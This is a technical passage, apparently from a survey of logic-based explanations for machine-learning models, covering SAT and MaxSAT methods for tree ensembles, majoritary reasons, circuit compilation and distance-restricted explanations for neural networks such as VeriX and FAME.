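The explanation is that she has 8 in the exam and 4 for the project. She can't get a C with that exam score or an A with that project score. The deletion algorithm uses two runs per feature instead of a solver call. Marques-Silva describes a corresponding algorithm for contrastive explanations, which starts with every feature free and fixes them one by one.

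The algorithms in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021) work for any monotone model, even one whose inner workings are secret. However, they require the model to be monotone, which is hard to check after it has been built. Shih and colleagues note that this check is generally difficult even for a Bayesian network classifier. The algorithms are therefore most useful for models designed to be monotone.

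To list many explanations, Izza and colleagues use a SAT solver to pick a set of features that the explanations found so far do not rule out. If the set is sufficient for the prediction, a fast algorithm shrinks it to an abductive explanation. If not, a fast algorithm finds a contrastive one. The method needs one solver call per explanation and works for any model that has fast algorithms for both kinds.

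### Which questions are easy for which models

Barceló and colleagues used complexity theory to test the common belief that linear models and trees are more interpretable than neural networks. They count one kind of model as more interpretable than another if questions about its decisions are easier to answer. By this measure, linear models and trees are both more interpretable than neural networks, but neither is clearly more interpretable than the other.

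Linear models and decision trees differ in which explanation tasks are easy. For a linear model, we can find a smallest explanation by sorting the features. For a tree, we have to find a smallest hitting set, which is NP-hard. Counting how many inputs keep the prediction when some features are fixed is easy for a tree, because its paths never overlap and we can add up the inputs on each one. For a linear model, this counting is as hard as the number-partitioning problem that makes naive Bayes hard to compile.

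For monotone models, finding some explanation is easy, but finding a smallest one can be hard. For example, a model might output "yes" when every committee has at least one member present. If everyone is present, a smallest explanation is a smallest group that includes a member of every committee, so finding one is again the smallest hitting set problem. If the model instead outputs "yes" when at least one committee is complete, the same problem arises in finding the smallest change that alters the prediction.

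*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares questions about one decision with questions about the whole model. One global question is which set of features is enough to determine the prediction for every possible input. The smallest such set consists of all the features that can change the prediction for at least one input. In a decision tree, we can find these features by comparing pairs of paths.

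For a linear model, it is hard to find out whether a feature ever affects the decision. The classifier from the number-partitioning proof adds or subtracts each whole number in a list. If we add a feature that raises or lowers the total by a half, it affects the decision only if the whole numbers can cancel out exactly, so finding out whether it does solves the partitioning problem. A linear model can therefore be hard to understand as a whole even when its individual decisions are easy to explain.

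A k-nearest-neighbour model gives an input the most common class among the k training examples closest to it. People often explain its decisions by showing those neighbours, but Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* that this is impractical when each example has hundreds or thousands of features. They found that computing explanations is easy in some cases and hard in others, depending on the distance used and on whether the features are discrete or continuous.

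One easy case for nearest-neighbor classifiers has k = 1, yes/no features and a distance that counts the features on which two inputs differ. To test whether some fixed features are sufficient, one can set the free features to the values of each training example of another class in turn. This brings the input as close to that example as possible, relative to all the others. If the example is still not the nearest, no other choice of values can make it the nearest. For the harder cases, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues use SAT solvers and integer programming.

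The table compares the main kinds of model on four questions. "Fast" means that a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

| Model | Find one abductive explanation | Find a smallest one | Find the fewest features whose change alters the prediction | Find all features that ever matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes and other linear models | fast | fast | fast | NP-hard |
| Decision tree | fast | NP-hard | fast | fast |
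| Monotone model | fast | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| k nearest neighbours | depends on distance and features | depends on distance and features | depends on distance and features | – |
| Neural network with hidden layers | hard; checking sufficiency is coNP-complete | hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The polynomial-time results for decision trees apply to a single tree. In a random forest, where many trees vote, finding even one abductive explanation is hard.

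## Random forests and boosted trees

Random forests and boosted trees combine many decision trees into one model. In a random forest, each tree learns from a random part of the data and votes for a class, and the forest predicts the class with the most votes. In boosted trees, each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and the model adds up the trees' scores instead of counting votes. Tree ensembles are sometimes more accurate than neural networks on tabular data, so many of the models that people want explained are tree ensembles.

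### Why a vote makes the problem hard

To check whether a set of features is sufficient in a single tree, we only need to see whether they rule out every path to another class. In a forest, a counterexample has to follow one path in every tree. Enough of these paths must end in another class to change the prediction, and all of them must be compatible with one another. A forest of 100 trees with eight paths each has about 10⁹⁰ combinations of paths.

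A clever algorithm might avoid most of these combinations, but Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, proved that no algorithm is likely to be fast on every forest. Their proof turns any formula of the form "(… and …) or (… and …)" into a forest. Each bracket becomes a tree that votes "yes" exactly when the bracket is true. If there are n brackets, the forest also gets n − 1 trees that always vote "yes". The university's admissions rule has three brackets, so it becomes a forest of five trees:

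| Tree | Votes "admit" if |
|---|---|
| 1 | W and G |
| 2 | W and F and E |
| 3 | F and E and G |
| 4 and 5 | always |

A majority needs three votes, and trees 4 and 5 always supply two, so one true bracket is enough for admission. The forest therefore makes the same decisions as the rule, and the explanations of an admission are the formula's prime implicants that match the applicant. Checking whether a combination of values is a prime implicant of such a formula is D^p-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in D^p. Checking whether a set of features is an abductive explanation of a forest's decision is therefore D^p-complete too.

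Finding an explanation is also hard. If a formula is always true, the forest that encodes it always predicts "yes", and the only abductive explanation is the empty set. A fast algorithm for finding one explanation could therefore be used to check quickly whether any such formula is always true, which is a coNP-complete problem.

In *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2026) extend the result to boosted trees by rewriting a forest as a boosted model. They copy each tree once per class. The copy for a class gives a score of 1 on paths that vote for that class and 0 on all others, so adding the scores counts the votes. For example, a forest with three trees and three classes becomes a boosted model with nine trees. The new model is not much larger than the forest, so a fast method for boosted trees would also be fast for forests.

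### Trees and votes as a SAT formula

Izza and Marques-Silva use a small forest that predicts heart disease from four features. Their example patient has blocked arteries, chest pain, poor circulation and a weight of 70.

| Tree | Votes "disease" if | Vote for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | arteries are blocked and there is chest pain | disease |
| 2 | circulation is poor and weight is above 75 | no disease |
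| 3 | circulation is good and arteries are blocked, or circulation is poor and there is chest pain | disease |

In the SAT formula, each path becomes an "if … then" constraint, such as "if arteries are blocked and there is chest pain, then tree 1 votes for disease". Further constraints make each tree vote for exactly one class. A final constraint requires a different prediction, which here means at least two votes for "no disease".

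Suppose we fix blocked arteries and chest pain and free the other two features. Tree 1 must vote for disease. Tree 3 must too, because blocked arteries are enough if circulation is good and chest pain is enough if circulation is poor. At most one tree can vote for "no disease", so the solver finds no counterexample. If we also free chest pain, the solver finds a patient without it, for whom trees 1 and 2 vote for "no disease". The same happens if we free blocked arteries instead. The only abductive explanation is therefore {blocked arteries, chest pain}.

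A forest only compares a feature with the thresholds in its trees, so the solver doesn't need the patient's exact weight. The encoding divides each feature's range into intervals at these thresholds and uses one yes/no variable per interval. If the lowest threshold for weight is 75, an explanation containing "weight is 70" holds for every weight up to 75. This answers much of the objection that abductive explanations cover regions with no volume, although a large forest can have so many thresholds that the intervals become narrow.

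Counting the votes takes more work when there are many trees and classes. A rival class wins if it has more votes than the predicted class, or the same number if it wins ties. Izza and Marques-Silva replace this comparison with a single count. In a forest of 100 trees, they add the number of trees that vote for the rival to the number that do not vote for the predicted class. The rival wins if the sum is at least 101, or at least 100 if it wins ties. For example, if the rival has 40 votes and the predicted class has 35, the sum is 40 + 65 = 105, so the rival wins. Standard methods express such a count as Boolean constraints with helper variables. A model that recognises 26 letters has 25 rivals, but the formula needs only two counts, one for rivals that win ties and one for rivals that lose them, because the solver can choose which rival to compare.

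Izza and Marques-Silva tested their program on 32 datasets with 4 to 64 features and 2 to 26 classes. Each forest had 100 trees, and the maximum number of tests per path ranged from three to eight, depending on the dataset. The table shows six of the datasets.

| Dataset | Features | Classes | Variables in the formula | Constraints | Average time | Longest time | Average time, Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
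| banknote | 4 | 2 | 8,068 | 16,776 | 0.02 s | 0.03 s | 0.19 s |
| sonar | 60 | 2 | 9,938 | 20,537 | 0.09 s | 0.43 s | 23.02 s |
| spambase | 57 | 2 | 13,055 | 28,284 | 0.11 s | 0.50 s | 6.18 s |
| letter | 16 | 26 | 28,991 | 68,148 | 1.61 s | 6.91 s | 2.48 s |
| vowel | 13 | 11 | 44,523 | 88,696 | 1.15 s | 4.52 s | 1.67 s |
| karhunen | 64 | 10 | 36,708 | 70,224 | 2.78 s | 14.64 s | 28.15 s |

The average time was above one second only for the letter, vowel and karhunen datasets, which all have at least ten classes. Over all datasets, the program was faster than Anchors on 8,438 of 8,746 instances, and Anchors took 14 times as long on average.

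Marques-Silva uses this result in his 2022 survey to rebut what he calls the misconception that logic is inadequate for reasoning about machine-learning models. The result shows that a D^p-complete problem can be easy to solve in practice. The comparison with Anchors is more limited, because Anchors needs only the model's outputs, while the SAT method needs the trees themselves. Anchors was also faster on about a third of the instances for the letter and vowel datasets.

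### Boosted trees and the rival's largest advantage

In a boosted model, each tree belongs to one class and contributes a positive or negative score to it. One tree with a large score can outweigh several with small scores, so counting trees is not enough to determine the prediction. The first exact method for boosted trees, from 2019, passed the sums of these scores to an SMT solver, which slows down when the sums are long. Writing sums of arbitrary decimal numbers as Boolean constraints can also take a lot of computation.

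*Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues, 2022) keeps the sums out of the constraints, which describe only the paths an input follows. Instead, a MaxSAT solver maximises a rival class's total score minus the predicted class's total. If the maximum is negative for every rival, the fixed features guarantee the prediction. Otherwise, the solver has found a counterexample.

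Their example is a model that classifies iris flowers as setosa, versicolor or virginica, with two trees per class. The flower has a sepal length of 5.1, a sepal width of 3.5, a petal length of 1.4 and a petal width of 0.2. The classes score 0.723, −0.404 and −0.416, so the model predicts setosa. With the deletion algorithm, the rivals' largest advantages are:

| Feature freed | Versicolor's largest advantage | Virginica's largest advantage | Result |
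|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | −1.126 | −1.139 | sepal length stays free |
| Sepal width | −0.082 | −1.139 | sepal width stays free |
| Petal length | 1.057 | 0.578 | fix petal length again |
| Petal width | −0.082 | −1.139 | petal width stays free |

The explanation is the petal length alone. With a petal length of 1.4, setosa always scores 0.723, and versicolor can reach at most 0.641, if the sepal is narrow. The value −0.082 is versicolor's highest score minus setosa's.

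A MaxSAT solver maximizes the total weight of the conditions it satisfies, and these weights can't be negative. When a leaf of a tree has a negative score, the encoding instead assigns a positive weight of the same size to avoiding that leaf, then subtracts a constant from the final total.

Finding the exact maximum for every rival and every feature would be slow, and Ignatiev and colleagues save time in three ways:

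- **Stopping early.** Only the sign of the advantage matters. The solver begins with the total it would get if it could collect every reward, and lowers this bound whenever it finds a group of conditions that cannot all hold. It can stop when the bound falls below zero, or when it finds an input for which the advantage is not negative.
- **Reusing conflicts.** The description of the trees stays the same from one question to the next, and only the fixed features change. The solver therefore stores the groups of incompatible conditions and uses them again wherever they still apply.
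- **Starting with the large scores.** The solver first deals with the largest rewards and then adds smaller ones. In the iris example, it groups the rewards for virginica against setosa into two of about 0.72, two of about 0.42 and one of 0.16.

They tested the method on 21 datasets with 50 trees per class and at most three or four tests per path. The SMT and MaxSAT methods returned the same explanation for each instance and differed only in speed.

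| Dataset | Features | Classes | MaxSAT, average | SMT, average | Anchors, average | Instances on which Anchors was fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wdbc | 30 | 2 | 0.42 s | 0.66 s | 8.55 s | 0% |
| ionosphere | 34 | 2 | 0.62 s | 2.20 s | 7.51 s | 0% |
| pendigits | 16 | 10 | 3.99 s | 29.45 s | 13.92 s | 1% |
| spambase | 57 | 2 | 10.13 s | 42.78 s | 6.74 s | 48% |
| vowel | 13 | 11 | 11.94 s | 60.50 s | 11.85 s | 56% |
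| texture | 40 | 11 | 24.68 s | 150.86 s | 51.46 s | 48% |

Over all instances, the MaxSAT method took 3.2 seconds on average, the SMT method 16.7 and Anchors 10.2. The gap between the two exact methods was widest on the hardest data. For texture, the SMT method took up to 25 minutes per explanation and the MaxSAT method at most 41 seconds, although the MaxSAT formula had 18 times as many constraints. On the three slowest datasets, however, Anchors was the fastest method about half the time, so the general claim that the MaxSAT method is 2 to 10 times faster than Anchors does not hold there.

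In 2026, Izza and colleagues put the different kinds of ensemble into a common form. Every path of every tree adds a weight to one class, and the ensemble predicts the class with the largest total. A forest that votes is the special case in which all weights are 1. The common form also covers forests whose trees give each class a probability instead of a single vote, as in scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. The MaxSAT method now works for these forests too, and it can look for smallest explanations. Izza and colleagues also use the SAT encoding of forests to check whether changing a sensitive feature, such as gender, could alter a decision.

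The models in these experiments are small by current standards, and their paths are short. In *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles* (2026), Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva write that the SAT and MaxSAT methods "often fail to scale" as the number and depth of the trees grow. Two of them helped invent these methods, which makes the admission more credible. All three suggest using ensembles of rules instead of trees, because rules have a simpler structure.

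### Majoritary reasons

Audemard, Bellart and colleagues in Lens proposed a kind of explanation that is easier to compute. Their paper *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) defines a majoritary reason as a set of features that, when fixed at the instance's values, separately guarantees the vote of each tree in a majority of the forest. No feature can be removed from the set without losing this property.

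A majoritary reason always guarantees the prediction, but it can contain features that have no effect on it. Take a forest of three trees with two yes/no features:

- Tree 1 votes "yes" if x₁ is 1.
- Tree 2 votes "yes" if x₂ is 1.
- Tree 3 votes "yes" if x₂ is 0.

Exactly one of trees 2 and 3 votes "yes", whatever x₂ is, so tree 1 decides the outcome. For the input (1, 1), the only abductive explanation is {x₁}. But fixing x₁ guarantees only tree 1's vote, and a majoritary reason must guarantee two votes. The only majoritary reason is {x₁, x₂}, which guarantees the votes of trees 1 and 2, although x₂ is irrelevant to the prediction.

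The difference arises because an abductive explanation allows the trees that make up the majority to change from one input to another, but a majoritary reason does not. Audemard and colleagues proved that even the shortest majoritary reason can have arbitrarily many more features than any abductive explanation.

In return, majoritary reasons are easy to compute. The deletion algorithm can check the trees one at a time, without considering how their paths combine. Its running time is proportional to the number of features times the size of the forest. Finding a shortest majoritary reason is NP-complete, whereas finding a shortest abductive explanation is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. A MaxSAT solver can search for a shortest majoritary reason directly. It must choose more than half of the trees and block every path in them that leads to the other class, using as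 few features as possible.

Audemard and colleagues compared the explanations on 15 datasets, using 250 instances from each and allowing ten minutes per explanation. The search for a shortest abductive explanation finished for only ten instances, all from one dataset. The solver found shortest majoritary reasons within the limit on a dataset about whether students found jobs, which had 13 features and a forest of 25 trees. The solver failed to do so on gisette, which has 5,000 features taken from images of the digits 4 and 9. For gisette, they used a solver that improves its answer step by step, and within ten seconds it found sets significantly shorter than the abductive explanations.

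Even the majoritary reasons from the fast algorithm were slightly shorter than the abductive explanations in most cases. This is surprising because a majoritary reason is a sufficient set, so it always contains an abductive explanation, which cannot be longer. The likely cause is that the researchers ran the fast algorithm with 50 random orders of the features and kept the shortest result, but computed only one abductive explanation per instance. The main advantage of majoritary reasons is therefore speed, which makes it practical to search for a short set. One could then use a SAT solver to remove any features that the set does not need.

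### Compiling a forest with a sorting network

SAT and MaxSAT methods usually compute one explanation at a time, but some questions concern all possible explanations. For example, to test whether a feature is relevant, one can look for a sufficient set that stops being sufficient without that feature. Marques-Silva reports that for random forests, a method that tries candidate sets and uses each failure to narrow the search is orders of magnitude faster than solving the whole problem in a single solver call.

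Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, instead compile the forest, as the UCLA group had done with Bayesian networks. They want a formula for each class that contains only feature variables, so that they can derive the complete reason for any decision. A SAT encoding is unsuitable because it also contains helper variables that count the votes.

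They count votes without helper variables by using a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparators. Each comparator takes two values, a and b, and puts the larger first. If "yes" counts as larger than "no", the larger value is "a or b" and the smaller is "a and b", so a comparator needs only one "or" and one "and". After sorting, all the "yes" votes come first, so the second output is "yes" exactly when at least two trees have voted "yes".

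For three trees with votes a, b and c, the second output is:

((a or b) and c) or (a and b)

In the forest that showed the difference between majoritary reasons and abductive explanations, the votes are "x₁", "x₂" and "not x₂". The formula becomes:

((x₁ or x₂) and not x₂) or (x₁ and x₂)

This simplifies to x₁, so the irrelevant feature disappears. For more than two classes, the network compares two at a time by sorting the trees that vote for one together with the trees that do not vote for the other.

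This step took at most 7.11 seconds per forest in the main comparison, while an older compiler took up to 55 minutes on the same datasets. With 1,000 trees per forest, the slowest took 324 seconds. But these circuits do not yet give the complete reason quickly, so Ji and Darwiche also build decision graphs in which no path tests for a value that an earlier test has ruled out. They build these by combining the trees' graphs inside the sorting network, and they know of no useful upper bound on the time this takes.

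| Dataset | Trees | Compilation time per class | Nodes per class | Abductive explanations per decision | Time to list them | Features to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xd6 | 100 | 1.7 s | 43 | 4.6 | under 0.001 s | 1.29 |
| iris | 100 | 3.9 s | 119 | 1.0 | under 0.001 s | 1.00 |
| shuttle | 50 | 126 s | 29,637 | 3.8 | 0.002 s | 1.15 |
| ionosphere | 16 | 455 s | 581,795 | 761 | 77 s | 1.73 |
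| ann-thyroid | 100 | 2,228 s | 293,176 | 3.5 | 0.03 s | 1.25 |
| wine | 25 | 3,155 s | 2,560,011 | 40 | 1.3 s | 1.41 |

All values in the table are averages. The last column gives the robustness of a decision, which is the smallest number of features whose values have to change to alter it. Ji and Darwiche compute it from the complete reason with three rules:

- A single condition counts as 1, because changing one feature makes it false.
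- For an "and", take the smallest number among its parts, since one false part is enough.
- For an "or", add the numbers of its parts, since all of them must become false. This works only if the parts have no features in common.

For the university applicant with all four features, the complete reason is:

(W or F) and (W or E) and (W or G) and (F or G) and (E or G)

Each bracket counts as 2, so the robustness is 2. She would have to lose two features to be rejected, which is consistent with her five contrastive explanations.

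The average robustness was below two on all 19 datasets, so changing a single feature was often enough to alter a decision. That change can be large or unrealistic, however.

The compiler can also list every shortest way to alter a decision, including the new feature values. When features have more than two values, as in the dolphin example, not every change to the features in a contrastive explanation alters the decision. The compiler uses a more detailed version of the complete reason, which tracks sets of values, to list only changes that alter the decision.

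Compilation is slow. The paths in these forests have at most four tests, and Ji and Darwiche used fewer than 50 trees for seven of the 19 datasets. Izza and Marques-Silva's SAT method needed 0.13 seconds per explanation for a forest of 100 trees on the ann-thyroid data. Compiling one class took 2,228 seconds, enough time for about 17,000 such explanations. This comparison is rough because the forests and computers differed. Compilation is worthwhile for studying many decisions of one small forest in detail, but a SAT solver is better for explaining a few decisions.

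### Errors in the explainers

An exact method guarantees its explanations only if the program that implements it is correct and describes the right model. Even the way a forest combines its trees can cause a mismatch. Izza and colleagues describe a forest of three trees in which each tree gives every kind of iris a probability. For a flower with a sepal length of 5, a sepal width of 3, a petal length of 5 and a petal width of 1, the trees give:

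| Tree | Vote | Setosa | Versicolor | Virginica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | setosa | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | virginica | 0 | 0.166 | 0.833 |
| 3 | versicolor | 0 | 0.904 | 0.095 |
| Total | one vote each | 1.000 | 1.070 | 0.928 |

Scikit-learn averages the probabilities, so it predicts versicolor. If the trees vote, the three classes tie. Izza and Marques-Silva break ties in favor of the first class listed, here setosa, while Ji and Darwiche place the flower in all three classes. An explainer that counts votes could therefore give a valid proof for setosa when the scikit-learn model predicts versicolor. Izza and Marques-Silva avoided this mismatch in their experiments by changing scikit-learn's forests so that the trees vote.

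In November 2025, Xuanxiang Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva published *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers*, a case study of PyXAI, the Lens group's program for explaining tree-based models. Marques-Silva cites it as a demonstration that publicly available logic-based explainers can have bugs, and adds that formal guarantees matter only if people can check that the programs provide them. All four have developed competing programs, but anyone can run the original model on a counterexample to confirm that a supposed explanation is not sufficient.

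Showing that an explanation is correct is harder, because random tests can miss a counterexample. A second program with its own encoding can repeat the check, and some solvers can produce a proof that a separate, much simpler program verifies. However, such a proof does not show that the encoding matches the model.

Another approach is to prove that the explainer itself is correct. In 2023, researchers did this for monotone classifiers with a computer-checked proof. Monotone classifiers are a good place to start because explaining them requires no encoding or solver. A similar proof for forests would have to cover the translation of the trees, the counting of the votes and the solver's answers.

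## Neural networks and explanations valid near one input

Researchers can still compute exact abductive explanations over the whole feature space only for very small neural networks, and Marques-Silva sees no progress on the problem since 2019. Most have therefore weakened the guarantee, requiring the prediction to stay the same only for inputs within a chosen distance of the instance. Each step of the deletion algorithm then checks whether a small change to some features can alter the class, which neural network verifiers could already do.

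### What a distance limit changes

Let ε be the chosen distance. A set of features A is sufficient within ε if

∀x ∈ D: [xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ A, and |xᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ ε for every i ∉ A] → κ(x) = c

A distance-restricted explanation is a set that meets this condition and would no longer meet it if it lost any one feature.

Suppose a model has two features with values from 0 to 1 and outputs class 1 if 2x₁ + x₂ is at least 2. The instance to explain is (1, 1). Lowering either feature lowers the sum, so the worst case for a free feature is its lowest allowed value.

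| ε | Lowest total, only x₁ free | Lowest total, only x₂ free | Lowest total, both free | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (whole space) | 1 | 2 | 0 | {x₁} |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | {x₁} and {x₂} |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.4 | the empty set |

Over the whole space, x₂ is irrelevant. At a distance of 0.5, fixing x₂ alone is enough, because x₁ can no longer fall far enough to change the class. At 0.2, no feature needs to be fixed. The explanations change at ε = 1/2 and ε = 1/3, although the model and the instance stay the same.

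A set that is sufficient for one distance is also sufficient for every smaller one, but it may then contain unnecessary features. The hitting-set duality still holds, because its proof does not depend on which inputs are allowed. At distance 0.5, for example, the only contrastive explanation is {x₁, x₂}, and its minimal hitting sets are {x₁} and {x₂}. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) showed in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* that one can treat the distance limit as an extra constraint on the model and apply the existing theory of abductive explanations.

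Limiting an explanation to inputs near the instance helps because it narrows the range of every unit in the network. The two-unit block from the 2019 experiments computes 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 and x₁ + x₂ + 1 and replaces negative totals with zero. With inputs from 0 to 5, the first total ranges from −6 to 9, so a solver has to check both the case where that unit outputs its total and the case where it outputs zero. Within 0.5 of the instance (1, 3), the first total lies between −3.5 and −0.5 and the second between 4 and 6. The first unit therefore always outputs zero, the second always outputs its total, and class 2 can be shown to win without a solver call.

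### Adversarial examples and empty explanations

An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from another but gets a different class. A network is robust at an instance if there is no adversarial example within ε, or equivalently, if the empty set of features is sufficient within ε. If there are adversarial examples, the contrastive explanations are the inclusion-minimal sets of features that an attacker would have to change, and every distance-restricted explanation contains at least one feature from each of these sets. Marques-Silva described this relationship as well known by 2024.

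The more robust a network is, the less there is to explain. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) illustrates this with a handwritten 0. When the limit on each pixel's change, ε, is 100 per cent of the pixel's range, the network's prediction depends on many pixels. More pixels become free as ε falls to 10 and then 5 per cent, and at 1 per cent all of them are free. The paper concludes that a meaningful explanation then requires a larger ε, and suggests colouring each pixel by the largest change at which it can stay free.

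An explanation with a small ε therefore identifies features that, if held fixed, keep the prediction the same when the other features change slightly. This is narrower than explaining why the model chose that class. It is useful for camera images, in which every pixel varies a little with the light. It is less useful to someone refused a loan, who wants to know whether her income mattered at all, not just whether a 5 per cent change would have mattered.

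A small numerical change is meaningless for yes/no features, but one can limit how many features change. The university applicant with all four features keeps her place whichever one she loses, so her explanation is empty if only one feature may change. If up to two may change, all five of her contrastive explanations are possible again, and she has the same three abductive explanations as over the whole feature space.

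### Film reviews and tweets

La Malfa and colleagues used a distance limit to explain networks that classify film reviews and tweets as positive or negative. These networks represent each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, five numbers long in their experiments. Each word is a feature, and an explanation is a smallest set of words that guarantees the class while the embeddings of the other words vary within the limit.

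If word embeddings can vary without limit, the explanation is usually the whole text. Even when each number in an embedding could change by at most 0.1, the shortest explanation for one review, "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", contained every word. La Malfa and colleagues therefore preferred a limit based on vocabulary. For each word, they took the k words with the closest embeddings (k was often 15 or 25) and let the word's embedding vary within the smallest box that contains them all.

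This box includes many points that correspond to no word, so the guarantee is stricter than necessary in that respect. The box also leaves out most of the vocabulary. The embeddings were trained on the same sentiment task, which tends to group words with similar sentiment together. The guarantee therefore mostly covers replacing a word with others of similar sentiment, and it does not mean that the words outside the explanation had no influence.

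To find the smallest explanations, La Malfa and colleagues adapted the hitting-set algorithm of 2019 and a second algorithm that searches for the largest set of words that can vary. The first often failed to finish until they added quick attacks that look for counterexamples with few changed words. An explanation must include at least one of the changed words from each counterexample, so counterexamples with fewer changes narrow the search more. For the tweet-length review "this one is not nearly as dreadful as expected", the attacks cut the time from 115 seconds to 10. The second algorithm took 0.44 seconds on this text but was slower on others.

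Running time rose steeply with the distance. Raising the numerical limit from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the second algorithm's average time from 8 seconds to 42 minutes, and the average explanation length from 5 words to 7.5. The networks had at most about 20,000 parameters, and the texts at most 100 words.

The explanations revealed some faults in the networks. One network labelled the "not nearly as dreadful" review negative because it relied on the word "not" and missed the double negation. La Malfa and colleagues also searched for explanations that leave out proper names. None existed for a review of an Austin Powers film, so changing only the names, within the limit, could reverse the decision, which makes it biased by Darwiche and Hirth's criterion.

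### VeriX and the choice of which pixels to free first

Wu and colleagues applied the same idea to images with VeriX, a program that runs the deletion algorithm on the pixels and uses the verifier Marabou for each check. For every pixel in the explanation, VeriX also produces a slightly altered image that the network would classify differently.

These images help readers understand explanations that look odd. For example, an explanation for a handwritten 2 includes dark background pixels that help rule out a 0 or a 3.

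To choose the order of the pixels, VeriX runs a quick test that changes each pixel on its own and measures how far the score of the predicted class falls. It then frees the least sensitive pixels first. On digit images of 784 pixels, with a limit of 5 per cent, the average explanation had 181 pixels, compared with 294 for a random order, and took about three minutes. On traffic signs, with a limit of 0.5 per cent, the average was 357 pixels, compared with 384 for a random order, and an explanation took 14 minutes.

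Wu and colleagues also explained a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway from a 27-by-54-pixel picture taken by a camera on the wing. Here the explanation guarantees that the estimate stays within a chosen margin. It contains the painted lines, as expected, but sometimes also an empty patch at the bottom of the picture, probably because the network has to detect whether the centre line is there.

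A verifier that only computes ranges, without searching through cases, is faster but sometimes reaches no answer. VeriX then keeps the pixel it is testing fixed, so the explanation is still sufficient but may include unnecessary pixels. For the digits, such a verifier cut the time from 175 to 106 seconds, but the explanations grew from 181 to 331 pixels.

### Freeing many pixels at once

Testing pixels one by one takes hundreds of verifier calls per image. Testing them all separately in parallel would be wrong, because pixels that can each vary alone may not be able to vary together. In the example with ε = 0.5, either x₁ or x₂ can be free, but not both. VeriX+ (2024), Min Wu and colleagues' successor to VeriX, tests half of the remaining pixels together. If the verifier proves that they can all vary, VeriX+ frees them with one call; otherwise it splits them in half again. It also ranks pixels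 by a computed lower limit on the predicted class's score, and this ranking can matter more than the number of calls. In a later comparison on a small traffic-sign network, explanations averaged 737 pixels with VeriX's order and 357 with that of VeriX+.

Others speed up the computation in different ways. Izza and colleagues, in *Distance-Restricted Explanations* (2024), look for several counterexamples in parallel. This is safe because one can fix several necessary features at once. Bassan and colleagues, in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), work with a simplified version of the network and refine it where needed.

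Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, free whole groups of pixels without choosing an order in advance. Their method resembles the one for naive Bayes, in which each freed feature reduces the prediction's margin by a fixed amount and the total reduction must stay within that margin. A neural network has no such fixed amounts, but a range calculation can replace the network near the instance with a linear formula that never underestimates a rival class's advantage. This formula gives a worst-case reduction for each pixel, and these reductions can be added together.

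With more than two classes, each rival has its own margin. In one of their examples, the margin is 10 against class 1 and 20 against class 2:

| Feature | Cost against class 1 | Cost against class 2 | Largest share of a margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| j₁ | 2 | 8 | 0.4 |
| j₂ | 7 | 4 | 0.7 |
| j₃ | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |

The program first frees j₃, the feature with the smallest share, and then j₁. The two totals are then 5 and 11. Freeing j₂ as well would raise the first total to 12, above its margin of 10, so j₂ stays fixed. This shortcut doesn't always free as many features as possible, but in a single round it came within nine pixels of the best solution on average and ran about ten times faster than computing that solution.

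The linear formula is loose when all pixels can vary, so Boumazouza and colleagues calculate it for inputs in which at most m pixels change. They free a group of at most m pixels, then repeat the calculation with those pixels free and a new limit on how many others can change. Finally, they test the remaining pixels using only range calculations. The resulting explanation is sufficient, and no other single pixel passes their test, but a more precise verifier might still free some.

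To see how many, they first use attacks to find pixels that must stay fixed, then run VeriX+ on the others. The table shows averages for four small networks.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ | Pixels that attacks left in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 225 pixels, 9 s | 224 pixels, 14 s | 44 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 122 pixels, 6 s | 114 pixels, 34 s | 104 |
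| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 5 s | 333 pixels, 9 s | 12 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 7 s | 322 pixels, 138 s | 220 |

The attacks give a loose upper bound on the number of unnecessary pixels. On the convolutional traffic-sign network, for instance, 220 pixels were in doubt, but VeriX+ removed practically none. Even before this last step, FAME's sets can be smaller than those of VeriX+, because an explanation from which no pixel can be removed is not necessarily the smallest one. Boumazouza and colleagues report that FAME's explanations are consistently smaller, but their own figures show larger ones for the fully connected traffic-sign network.

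Boumazouza and colleagues also tried FAME on a ResNet, a network in which some connections skip layers, trained on the photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. The network has several thousand units, and exact methods ran out of time or memory. When each colour value could change by at most 2/255, one round freed only about 5 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeating the calculation freed an average of 476, in about 32 minutes per image. The full procedure adds a last step that can only free more pixels, but they report an average of 241 for it "across the full dataset", so the two averages probably cover different images. In both cases, more than half of the image stays fixed on average. They give no bound for the ResNet on how many of those fixed pixels are unnecessary.

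### When the verifier runs out of time

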